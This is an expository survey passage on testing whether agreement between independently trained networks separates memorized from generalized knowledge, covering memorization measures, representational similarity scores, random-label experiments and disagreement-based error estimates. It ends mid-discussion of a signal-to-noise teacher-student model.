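# Can agreement between independently trained models separate memorized content from generalized knowledge?

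## Memorization, generalization and how two networks are compared

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired outputs on a set of examples. The trained network usually handles many new inputs too, but it may also store details of particular examples, such as a wrong label on one photograph or a stranger's phone number. The general knowledge and the stored details share the same weights, and nothing marks which weights serve which. People who examine trained models want to separate the two because stored personal data is a privacy risk, and because a correct answer is weaker evidence of skill if it was in the training data.

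One proposal is to train several networks and compare them. A developer can repeat a training run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Every run can learn the regularities in the data, but how a run stores an arbitrary detail may depend on its random choices. The idea draws heavily on Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), which summarizes experiments on image classifiers and suggests that there are many ways to memorize training data but fewer ways to learn a solution that generalizes.

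The proposed test makes two inferences. The first is that anything several separately trained networks have in common is general knowledge. The second is that anything found in only one network is either memorized or idiosyncratic, meaning a learned behaviour that comparable models lack.

The inference that shared content is general can fail even if the inference that unshared content is memorized holds, and vice versa. Three language models might all recite the same software licence word for word because it appeared thousands of times in each model's training data. They would then share memorized content, though everything found in only one model could still be memorized too. Or only one of the three might have learned to add in base eight, correctly and for any numbers. That model would then have general knowledge the others lack, though everything the three share could still be general.

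The two halves of the Google Research remark support different inferences. If there are many ways to memorize, networks that memorize should differ, so a match between networks suggests generalization. If there are few ways to generalize, networks that generalize should be similar, so a mismatch suggests memorization. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue only for the second half. Each additional task a network must perform rules out some internal arrangements, so networks competent at many tasks have fewer arrangements available and should come to resemble each other. They conjecture that these networks converge on a statistical model of the world. But networks can also match for reasons other than competence, which the argument does not rule out. There are also exceptions to the premise that general solutions are few. Google Research also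 reported that networks with identical structure but different learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights) formed distinct clusters, which performed similarly but had very different internals.

### What counts as memorized

A network memorizes a training example when it fits the example in a way that depends on having seen it and would not follow from the rest of the data. For example, if a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "truck", all the other cat pictures suggest the answer "cat", so a network that answers "truck" must have learned that from the mislabelled photograph. A network generalizes when it learns structure that also gives correct results outside the training set. For instance, a language model has generalized if it correctly adds two numbers that did not appear together in its training data.

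Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made the definition of memorization exact. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th example, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is a trained network, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. If 98 of 100 networks trained with the mislabelled cat answer "truck", and 3 of 100 trained without it do, the value is 0.95. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. An ordinary cat with the correct label scores near zero, since networks that never saw the picture classify it correctly anyway. For passages of text, researchers call this kind of difference counterfactual memorization. The proposed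 test also compares networks, but it lacks this formula's control, which is that the networks differ in one known respect, whether example $i$ was in their training data.

A single model's output cannot show whether the model memorized an answer or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that asks for 2<sup>100</sup> and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that prints the digits may have stored them or done the multiplication. To measure memorization, they take the number of bits needed to encode a text with the help of a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the data, and subtract the number needed when the model under study is also available. If a passage takes 60 bits with the reference model alone and 20 with both models, the model under study holds 40 bits of what they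 call unintended memorization. With a reference model that can do arithmetic, the answer to 2<sup>100</sup> takes few bits to encode, so little of it can count as memorized.

For real text, Morris and colleagues used a large model of the same family as their reference, trained on much more data, including everything the smaller model had seen. If both models have stored a passage, it is left out of the memorization count as though it were general. The measure therefore relies on the inference that shared content is general, and is only as good as that inference.

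Memorized content can also be useful. Feldman's argument starts from the long tail of rare cases in real data. A dataset of bird photographs, for example, may hold only one picture of some species, and a training algorithm may be unable to classify other pictures of such a species correctly until it has memorized the label of that one. In a dataset of $n$ examples, an example is worth memorizing if it comes from a group that makes up around $1/n$ of all cases, but not if it is a one-off oddity. The algorithm can't tell from a single example which kind it has, so it has to memorize both to get the best accuracy.

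Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in practice. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every picture, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the pictures had a memorization value of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for removing a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test pictures on which accuracy depended noticeably on a memorized training picture, and for 1,298 of them it depended on only one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also proposes that memorized rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of rare features. So even a perfect test for memorization would not show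 which memorized content could be removed without hurting a model's performance.

Feldman and Zhang also compared memorization across architectures (the layout of a network's layers and connections) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The examples that one architecture memorized correlated strongly with those that others memorized, which bears directly on whether knowledge that networks share can be assumed to be general. This correlation is expected if the need for memorization comes from the data, because every network trained on the dataset will have trouble with a picture that no other example helps to classify.

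A model can also use both generalized knowledge and memorized content on the same input. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models trained on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers. For those problems, the models computed the correct sum in their earlier layers and replaced it with the memorized wrong answer in later ones. Comparing two such models on one of these problems could therefore find either general arithmetic or a memorized error, depending on the layer.

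### Why raw activations do not line up

An input passes through a network layer by layer. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. The list of a layer's activations for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these lists into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. For example, a thousand images and a layer of 512 neurons give a 1,000 by 512 matrix.

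Subtracting one such matrix from the other is not a reliable comparison, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping neurons 3 and 40 in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the matrix but leaves the network's computation unchanged. There is no reason to expect a detector for curved edges to appear in the same column in two runs with different seeds. The two networks may not even have matching neurons, since one can spread over ten neurons what the other concentrates in one.

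Two networks can be compared through the inputs they share. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. If both networks place lorries near buses and far from frogs, the tables agree, even if the networks' individual neurons don't match.

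### Three scores for internal similarity

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the score that Kornblith and colleagues built on this idea. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the matrices of two layers for the same inputs, after subtracting from each column its mean. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator takes every neuron of one layer with every neuron of the other, squares their dot product, and adds up the results. Multiplying the two tables of input similarities entry by entry and summing gives the same number. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

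The smallest useful example has one neuron per network and three inputs. Suppose network A's neuron outputs 4, 5 and 6. Subtracting the mean leaves (−1, 0, 1). Network B gives (−2, 1, 1) after the same step. Their dot product is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and its square is 9. The sums of squares are 2 for A and 6 for B, so the denominator is 2 × 6 = 12 and CKA is 9/12 = 0.75. A third network, C, gives (1, −2, 1) after the mean is subtracted. Its dot product with A is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so their CKA is 0. A's values rise steadily across the three inputs, while C has the same value for the first and third inputs and a lower one for the second, so a linear fit on C's values explains none of the variation in A's.

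When each layer has one neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation coefficient. Reversing the sign of the activations or multiplying them by ten doesn't change the score, so (10, 0, −10) scores the maximum of 1 against A. In layers with many neurons, reordering or rotating the neurons doesn't change the score either.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more freedom in matching two layers. It finds a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has used every direction in the smaller layer. The mean of these correlations can serve as a similarity score. Because the weights are free, the score does not change under any invertible linear change to either layer, even one that stretches one direction a thousandfold. For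 example, give A a second, faint neuron with activations (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), and give C a faint one with (−0.1, 0, 0.1). Each network's faint neuron is now a scaled-down copy of the other's strong one, so CCA finds both matches and returns a perfect 1. CKA, which weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, returns about 0.03. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a score with this invariance cannot distinguish one full-rank representation from another. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) replaced the plain mean with a weighted one that favours directions accounting for more of a layer's activity, and used it to compare networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels.

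Neighbour overlap does not use correlations. Each input's score is the fraction of its $k$ nearest neighbours in one representation that are also among its $k$ nearest in the other. If 4 of 10 neighbours match, the input scores 0.4, and the mean over all inputs is the score for the pair of models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score rises trivially to 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole collection, since every input is then a neighbour of every other. The score therefore means little without $k$ and the number of inputs. It also does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) stresses. If one network places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 along a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 300, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap at $k=1$ is perfect.

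Which of the three measures to trust depends partly on the task. Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA and CCA by training ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked which layer in another copy scored as most similar, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, and the CCA variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. All the measures tested, including CCA, did reasonably well on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

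A more basic difficulty is that the three scores measure different things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that "the same representation" has no fixed meaning until one states which transformations count as leaving a representation the same. CCA is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, while linear CKA and neighbour overlap are unchanged only by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. One paper can therefore report that networks converge and another that they don't, and both can be right about the score they used.

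### Agreement in outputs

We can compare two models' outputs directly, without these methods, because each output column has a fixed meaning, such as "cat" or "truck". Klabunde and colleagues define disagreement as the share of inputs on which the two models' top answers differ, so agreement is the share on which they match. An outsider can measure it through a public interface, without access to the weights.

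Agreement rates need careful interpretation because accurate models cannot disagree much. If one classifier errs on 5% of inputs and another on 7%, they must disagree on at least 2% and can disagree on at most 12%. Their agreement must therefore lie between 88% and 98%, regardless of how they work. Models can also agree by chance. With ten equally common answers, two models that guess at random agree 10% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales what is left, so 55% agreement in this setting becomes (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.5. In a group of models, each pair may agree often but on different inputs, so the fraction of inputs on which every model gives the same answer is a more direct measure of what *all* the models share.

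### Three questions for every comparison

"Independently trained" means only that the models were trained in separate runs. The networks in the Google Research summary differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, so any similarity between them could come from the world, from quirks of the shared dataset, or from the architecture. Two language models developed by further training the same pretrained model share even their starting weights, and with them everything the earlier model had memorized. Changing one factor at a time helps identify the source of a similarity. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image sets still developed similar early layers, and that untrained networks resembled them much less. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues showing that model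 size and the way of combining layers can also inflate similarity scores. A comparison therefore needs a null baseline, which is the score two models would reach without having learned anything in common.

How much two networks agree depends on whether they are compared on training inputs or fresh ones. Networks that fit every training label must agree on the training set, whether or not the labels make sense. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which had memorized the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on unseen inputs. Fresh inputs remove this forced agreement, but they can miss memorized content. A model that produces somebody's phone number only after the exact words that preceded it in training will look like any other model on prompts without those words. The difficulty of the inputs also matters, because two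 models may agree on easy inputs and disagree on unusual ones.

**Were internals or outputs compared?** Klabunde and colleagues note that when two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But models with similar outputs don't necessarily have similar representations. This matters for the premise that there are many ways to memorize, which concerns how a network stores something. Two networks can store the same phone number in quite different arrangements of weights and still print the same digits. Comparing their internals may then suggest that they memorized the number differently, even though their outputs may make them look like two models that know the same fact.

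## Image classifiers trained on true labels and on random labels

The evidence that networks share general knowledge but memorize differently comes largely from training them on random labels. Researchers replace the correct labels on ordinary photographs with random ones, so one frog might be labeled "truck" and another "horse". Nothing in the pictures predicts these labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. With ten classes, about one picture in ten keeps its correct label by chance.

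Large networks can fit random labels completely. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained VGG11, a standard image network, until it gave the assigned random label for every training photograph. On new photographs it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. The same network trained on correct labels also fitted every training photograph, but it was right on 83.7% of new ones. If comparing networks can separate memorization from generalization at all, it should do so here, with networks trained on true labels resembling each other and networks trained on random labels differing.

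### Five networks on true labels, five on random labels

Morcos and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained five networks on the true labels and five on random labels, all to almost zero training error. All ten had the same architecture, with eleven convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across a picture), and the networks within each group differed in their starting weights. Each image had the same random label in all five memorizing networks, so any difference between these networks lay in how they stored the labels.

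The distance between two layers came from the weighted version of CCA. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$-th matched pair of directions and $\alpha_i$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the distance is

$$d=1-\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i.$$

Suppose two layers have one pair of directions that correlates at 0.9 and another that correlates at 0.2, with weights of 80% and 20%. The distance is 1 − (0.72 + 0.04) = 0.24. An unweighted average would give a distance of 0.45 because it counts both pairs equally. Morcos and colleagues calculated the weighted distance on the training images for every pair of true-label networks, every pair of random-label networks, and every mixed pair.

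In the early layers, all the pairs were about equally similar. In the later layers, the true-label networks were much more similar to each other than the random-label networks were. In those layers, two networks that had memorized the same random labels were no more similar to each other than either was to a network trained on the true labels. Memorizing the same labels therefore produced no detectable similarity in how the later layers arranged the pictures.

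The pattern changed again at the final outputs, which are the probabilities a network assigns to each class. On training pictures, outputs were nearly identical within each group because every network had fitted its labels. On test pictures, only the true-label networks had outputs similar to one another.

However, the distance between true-label networks in the later layers was still well above zero, so a mismatch between two networks does not by itself indicate memorization. The result also depends on the measure. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which compare activations neuron by neuron, showed no difference between the true-label and random-label groups. Unweighted CCA showed the broad pattern but did not show that true-label networks grow more alike over the last two layers.

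The weighted measure may be unreliable too. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) applied it to two copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. By this measure, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. CKA did not have this problem. The absolute distances in the CIFAR-10 experiment may therefore be too high. The gap between the two groups is less likely to be an artifact, because the same measure produced both numbers, but evidence that does not rely on CCA would strengthen the case.

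### Generating the picture that a class responds to

Gu and Tresp compared outputs instead of layers, using pictures designed to bring out what a network has learned. Adjusting a picture directly to raise a network's output for a class such as "ship" may produce something that looks nothing like a photograph, and a second network's response to it would then mean little. To keep the pictures realistic, Gu and Tresp first trained a generator, a network that turns a list of 100 random numbers into a realistic picture, on the same photographs. They then adjusted only the 100 numbers, over 1,000 steps, until the generated picture strongly activated the chosen class in network A, and showed that picture to network B.

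They repeated this from 100 random starting points for each class and measured how far B's probabilities were from A's. For $C$ classes, with $x^{j*}$ the picture generated for class $j$, the dissimilarity is

$$\text{Dist}(A,B)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}D_{\text{KL}}\big(A(x^{j*})\,\|\,B(x^{j*})\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as B gives less probability to the classes that have high probability under A. If A gives "ship" a probability of 1 for a picture and B gives it 0.9, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If B gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 2.3.

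Gu and Tresp compared network A, a VGG11, separately with a VGG11 that had a different seed, a deeper network of the same family, and a ResNet32, which has a different architecture. When all the networks had trained on true labels, the dissimilarity was very low in each comparison. When all had trained on the same random labels, it was high, even between the two VGG11s. Gu and Tresp concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". Adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures did not change these results.

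The first half of that slogan is too strong. If an accurate network confidently classifies a generated picture as a ship, the picture probably looks like a ship, so another accurate network will classify it the same way even if it works differently inside. Morcos and colleagues' measurements inside the networks, including the distinct clusters they found at different learning rates, suggest that there is more than one way to learn. The second half has better support, since nothing forced the random-label networks to disagree. But the generated pictures were new to both networks, so the disagreement shows that networks extend the same memorized labels to new pictures differently, which is only indirect evidence about how they store the labels.

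Gu and Tresp also trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. The networks disagreed gradually more as the share of random labels rose, so disagreement seems to increase with the amount that networks have to memorize.

### Disagreement on unseen pictures

Attri and Guth ran the largest and most recent of these comparisons in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained three groups of 20 networks on CIFAR-10. One group had the real photographs with their true labels, and another had the real photographs with random labels. For the third, they replaced each photograph with random pixels, so neither the images nor their connection to the labels had any structure. The networks had three convolutional layers and one further hidden layer, and those within a group differed only in their starting weights.

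To measure disagreement, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities that network $m$ gives to the ten classes for one picture, $\bar p$ the average of these over all $M$ networks, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

$$\text{JSD}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

The subtraction separates disagreement between networks from each network's own uncertainty. On the scale they used, an even spread over ten classes has an entropy of 10. If ten of the networks assign all their probability to cat and the other ten assign all of theirs to truck, the average is an even split between two classes, with an entropy of about 3. Each network's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is about 3. If all 20 instead split their probability evenly between cat and truck, both terms are about 3 and the divergence is 0,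 because the networks' predictions are identical.

With true labels, disagreement among the 20 networks stayed low on both training and test pictures. With random labels, the networks disagreed on the training pictures while they were partway through memorizing them, then came to agree almost perfectly. On test pictures, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. This disagreement rules out one simple account of memorization, in which a network gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If the networks had all judged similarity in the same way, they would have agreed on the test pictures too.

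The agreement on training pictures was partly a result of the rule for stopping training. Attri and Guth stopped before the limit of 100 passes through the data only if the networks had fitted the labels almost completely and their predictions on the training pictures had a divergence of at most 0.001. The rule set no condition on the test pictures, and the disagreement there does not depend on how the two networks' neurons are lined up. That disagreement therefore supports the original result without sharing the weaknesses of CCA.

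Attri and Guth also calculated how much 20 networks would disagree if each network's top class were chosen independently at random, with the same confidence as the real networks. On test pictures, disagreement among the random-pixel networks was close to this level, while disagreement among the networks trained on real photographs with random labels was below it. This comparison was descriptive, not a statistical test, but it hints that networks may learn something in common from real photographs even when the labels are meaningless.

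### Why early layers match under random labels

The early layers in Morcos and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A filter in the first layer sees only a small patch of a picture, such as 3 by 3 pixels. Patches of photographs vary much more in some ways than in others. For instance, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so overall brightness varies a lot and checkerboard patterns are rare. The principal components of the patches are the directions of greatest variation, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along another. Maennel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training on random labels gives the first layer's weights the same principal components as the data.

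The proof uses symmetry and assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction. Flipping every input along the first principal component then leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The starting weights are equally likely after the flip, and the random labels are unrelated to any direction. So if training can produce a filter with components $w_1$ and $w_2$ along the first two principal components, it is equally likely to produce one with $-w_1$ and $w_2$. The average of $w_1w_2$ must equal its own negative, so it is zero. The same holds for every other pair of principal components, so the weights, like the data, are uncorrelated along them.

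Real photographs are not Gaussian, so the researchers checked the result on CIFAR-10. Across 70 networks trained on random labels, the main directions of the first-layer filters visibly matched those of the image patches. In a smaller network, the match held throughout training with both random and true labels. True labels make little difference here because a nine-pixel patch contains almost no information about whether the whole picture shows a frog or a truck. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) reports a similar pattern beyond the first layer. When a VGG-11 was trained on ImageNet with random labels, its filters had nearly the same main spatial patterns as those of a network trained on true labels.

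What these layers learn is useful for other tasks. Maennel and colleagues corrected for the growth of the weights during the first training and still found that networks trained first on random labels often learned a second set of pictures faster than new networks did. In a small network with three convolutional layers, the researchers got the same benefit without any labels by calculating the starting filters from the pictures alone. After 100 steps of ordinary training, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from a standard random start. Copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels gave the same improvement.

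The test therefore gives the right answer for early layers, even under the least favourable conditions. The training task was pure memorization, yet the networks shared general knowledge about photographs. In the later layers, by contrast, many neurons came to respond to very few new pictures, which sometimes slowed learning on the next task.

Some of the similarity between early layers does not come from learning, though. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) used CKA to compare networks during training with an unrelated network whose weights were still random, and found that their first layers remained similar. A first layer's output stays close to the input image, so some resemblance exists before training. Morcos and colleagues compared only trained networks in their three sets of pairs, so their experiment cannot separate this resemblance from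 what the early layers learned.

### Whether networks memorize in the same order

The experiments so far compare networks after training, but networks can also be compared by which examples they fit first. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) recorded the share of networks that classified each picture correctly after each pass through the data. If every network is right on half the pictures and they all learn in the same order, they will all be right on the same half. If they learn independently, about half of the networks will be right on a typical picture.

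Networks trained on true labels learned the pictures in a similar order. For 27 networks trained on ImageNet, most pictures were classified correctly by nearly all the networks or nearly none at every stage of training. Even networks with different architectures learned in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues then trained 100 networks on pictures of small mammals with shuffled labels. At each stage, the share of networks that classified each picture correctly clustered around the networks' average accuracy, as one would expect if each network memorized the pictures in its own order.

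Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, found the opposite. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and divided the number of pictures that all five got right by the number that at least one got right. This overlap was larger than the minimum possible given the networks' accuracy. Exceeding that minimum is weak evidence of agreement, because five networks that are each 80% accurate could have no picture that all five get right, while five independent networks would all be right on about 33% of pictures. Pliushch and colleagues report that the overlap also exceeded the level expected from independent networks.

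The two teams used different pictures, architectures and measures, so their results do not settle the question. Pliushch and colleagues suggest that the shared order comes from properties of the pictures, such as the number of distinct regions or the strength of the edges. This would be consistent with what Maennel and colleagues found in the early layers, and would also mean that networks can tend to memorize the same pictures early even if they store the labels differently.

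### From whole networks to single memorized examples

The experiments of Morcos and colleagues and of Attri and Guth compared whole networks that had memorized everything with networks trained on true labels. An auditor, however, usually has a model that mostly generalizes and needs to find out whether one particular answer is memorized. If just one of a network's 50,000 training pictures has a wrong label, a similarity score for a layer will hardly change.

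Memorizing many labels may also differ from memorizing one. Attri and Guth found that networks needed fewer passes through the data to memorize random labels when there were more of them. According to their fitted curve, a network needed about 59 passes to get 95% of 3,125 random labels right, but about 36 passes for 50,000. The same happened with random pixels. A network evidently does not store each label separately, so results for a fully random dataset may not apply to a single wrong label in an otherwise correct dataset.

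In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues came closer to the auditor's problem by randomizing half the labels in CIFAR-100. Early in training, their networks gave many mislabelled pictures their correct class, even though they were being trained to give the wrong one. Once the networks had memorized the wrong labels, the early layers still grouped the pictures by true class, and only the later layers regrouped them by assigned label. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training recovered much of the generalization that had been lost. Memorization was thus concentrated in the later layers, where Morcos and colleagues also found that memorizing networks differ from one another. But this study examined networks one at a time, so it does not show that two networks would store the same wrong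 label differently.

Networks trained on true labels also hold details about individual training pictures. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image Transformer on ImageNet with the correct labels. They also gave each training picture a second, random label and trained one extra layer to predict it from the network's internal activations, without changing the rest of the network for this task. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. It failed when the network's weights were untrained, and it did better when attached to later layers. The later layers therefore held enough detail to tell individual training pictures apart. The difference in convergence between true-label networks and memorizing ones is also largest in later layers, but it is not known whether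 true-label networks converge on these details too or only on general knowledge.

Networks that memorize random labels still retain information about the true classes. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) used the true labels to find the region of a layer's activations that each class occupied in networks trained on fully shuffled labels. They assigned each new picture to the class whose region it matched best. This gave 95% accuracy on handwritten digits and 69% on pictures of clothing, although the networks' own answers were at chance. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 4%, where chance is 1%.

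Some of this information may pass through from the picture without the networks learning it during training. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* that a layer trained on random labels was a worse basis for classifying digits than a layer with fixed random weights. In Maennel and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on random labels often helped. The results probably differ because Umar and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer, which had to both describe the picture and store its label. In a deeper network, the early layers can describe the picture and the later layers can store the label.

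The most serious limit for an auditor is that agreement between models can't reveal memorization on the memorized examples themselves. Networks trained on the same random labels almost always gave the same answers on the training pictures, and all of those answers depended on memorization. Treating shared answers as general knowledge would therefore have been wrong for the entire training set. Disagreement revealed the memorization only on new pictures, because the networks had no general rule to apply there.

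A network that has memorized a single wrong label still has a general rule for classifying new images. If several networks have memorized the same photograph of a cat mislabelled "truck", they will all answer "truck" for that photograph, and nearly all will answer "cat" for new cats. Their answers agree in both cases, so comparing them would not expose the error.

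## Noisy training data: when agreement and test accuracy come apart

Developers normally need new inputs with correct labels to measure a classifier's accuracy. If more similar networks were reliably more accurate, developers could compare networks instead. That would also support the idea that what networks share is general knowledge. Some experiments on ordinary photographs suggest that similarity and accuracy are linked, but the link weakens when the training data contains errors.

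### Similarity and accuracy across network widths

Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10, at 13 widths ranging from a quarter to seven times the usual number of filters per layer. The networks in each group differed only in their starting weights. Wider networks were more similar to each other and more accurate. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between their weighted CCA distance and their test accuracy was −0.96. Calculating the distance required only training pictures, so Morcos and colleagues suggested it might predict test accuracy without a separate set of labelled pictures.

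The similarity was mostly a result of training. As width increased, the distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, while the distance between untrained ones fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63. However, similarity and accuracy may be correlated only because greater width increases both. The correlation does not show that, among groups of the same width, more similar networks are more accurate. All the networks learned from true labels, so the experiment did not test the effect of label errors.

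### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Comparing outputs gives a more direct estimate. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on separate parts of a dataset until they fitted every training label. The share of new pictures on which two networks agreed was close to the test accuracy of either one. This match is not guaranteed, since two networks that each misclassify 30% of pictures could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of them.

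Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two networks' disagreement rate matches their test error almost as closely when they train on the same pictures as when they train on different ones. They trained ResNet18s, a standard type of image network, on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of new pictures. When the training pictures also differed, the error was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%. Comparing two networks' answers on unlabelled pictures can therefore give an estimate of their error rate.

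Jiang and colleagues explain the match through calibration. Imagine training a very large number of networks with the same procedure, and let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of them that assign picture $x$ to class $k$. This collection is calibrated if, for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

$$p\big(Y=k \mid \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)=q,$$

where $Y$ is the correct label. For example, among all the pictures that 90% of the networks call a cat, 90% must really be cats.

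Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on one of those pictures with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. 90% of the pictures are cats, which 10% of the networks get wrong, and 10% are dogs, which 90% of the networks get wrong. The error rate is therefore 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, the same as the disagreement rate. The two rates are equal for every value of $q$, so they are equal for the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues proved the same result for any number of classes.

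The calibration condition rules out mistakes that all the networks share. If every network labels certain pictures of dogs as cats, they agree on those pictures but are always wrong. The theorem therefore cannot show that shared answers are correct, because it assumes they are as reliable as the level of agreement implies.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration when the new data resembles the training data.

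Kirsch and Gal also tested calibration with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, even when the pictures came from CIFAR-10. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same classes from another source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so calibration does not fully explain the relationship in these experiments.

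Even where disagreement matches test error, it does so only on average. Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks disagreed more often than they were wrong on some pictures and less often on others. These differences roughly cancelled out over the whole test set. Disagreement can therefore estimate how many of a model's answers are wrong, but it is much less reliable for identifying which ones.

Label errors create a further problem, because memorizing them can change a network's answers on pictures it has never seen. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures as "animal" or "object", but labelled 30% of the cats "object". A network that fitted all these labels then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, but most other animals correctly.

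Suppose two networks trained this way each misclassify 30% of new cats, and make their mistakes independently. Both answer "animal" for 49% of the cats and both answer "object" for 9%, so they disagree on the remaining 42%. If the test labels were also wrong for a random 30% of the cats, each network's answer would differ from the label 42% of the time. Disagreement would therefore match each network's error against equally noisy labels (42%), not its error against correct labels (30%).

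### Signal, noise and the interpolation threshold

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied noise in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A "teacher" with weights $w^*$ produces a number for each input $x_i$, and random noise $\epsilon_i$ is added:

$$y_i=w^*\cdot x_i+\epsilon_i.$$

Two "student" networks with different starting weights each learn from their own set of $n$ examples. Both sets come from the same teacher but have different inputs and noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise, $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_\epsilon^2$. With the inputs scaled as in this model, an SNR of 5 means that the teacher's output has five times the variance of the noise.

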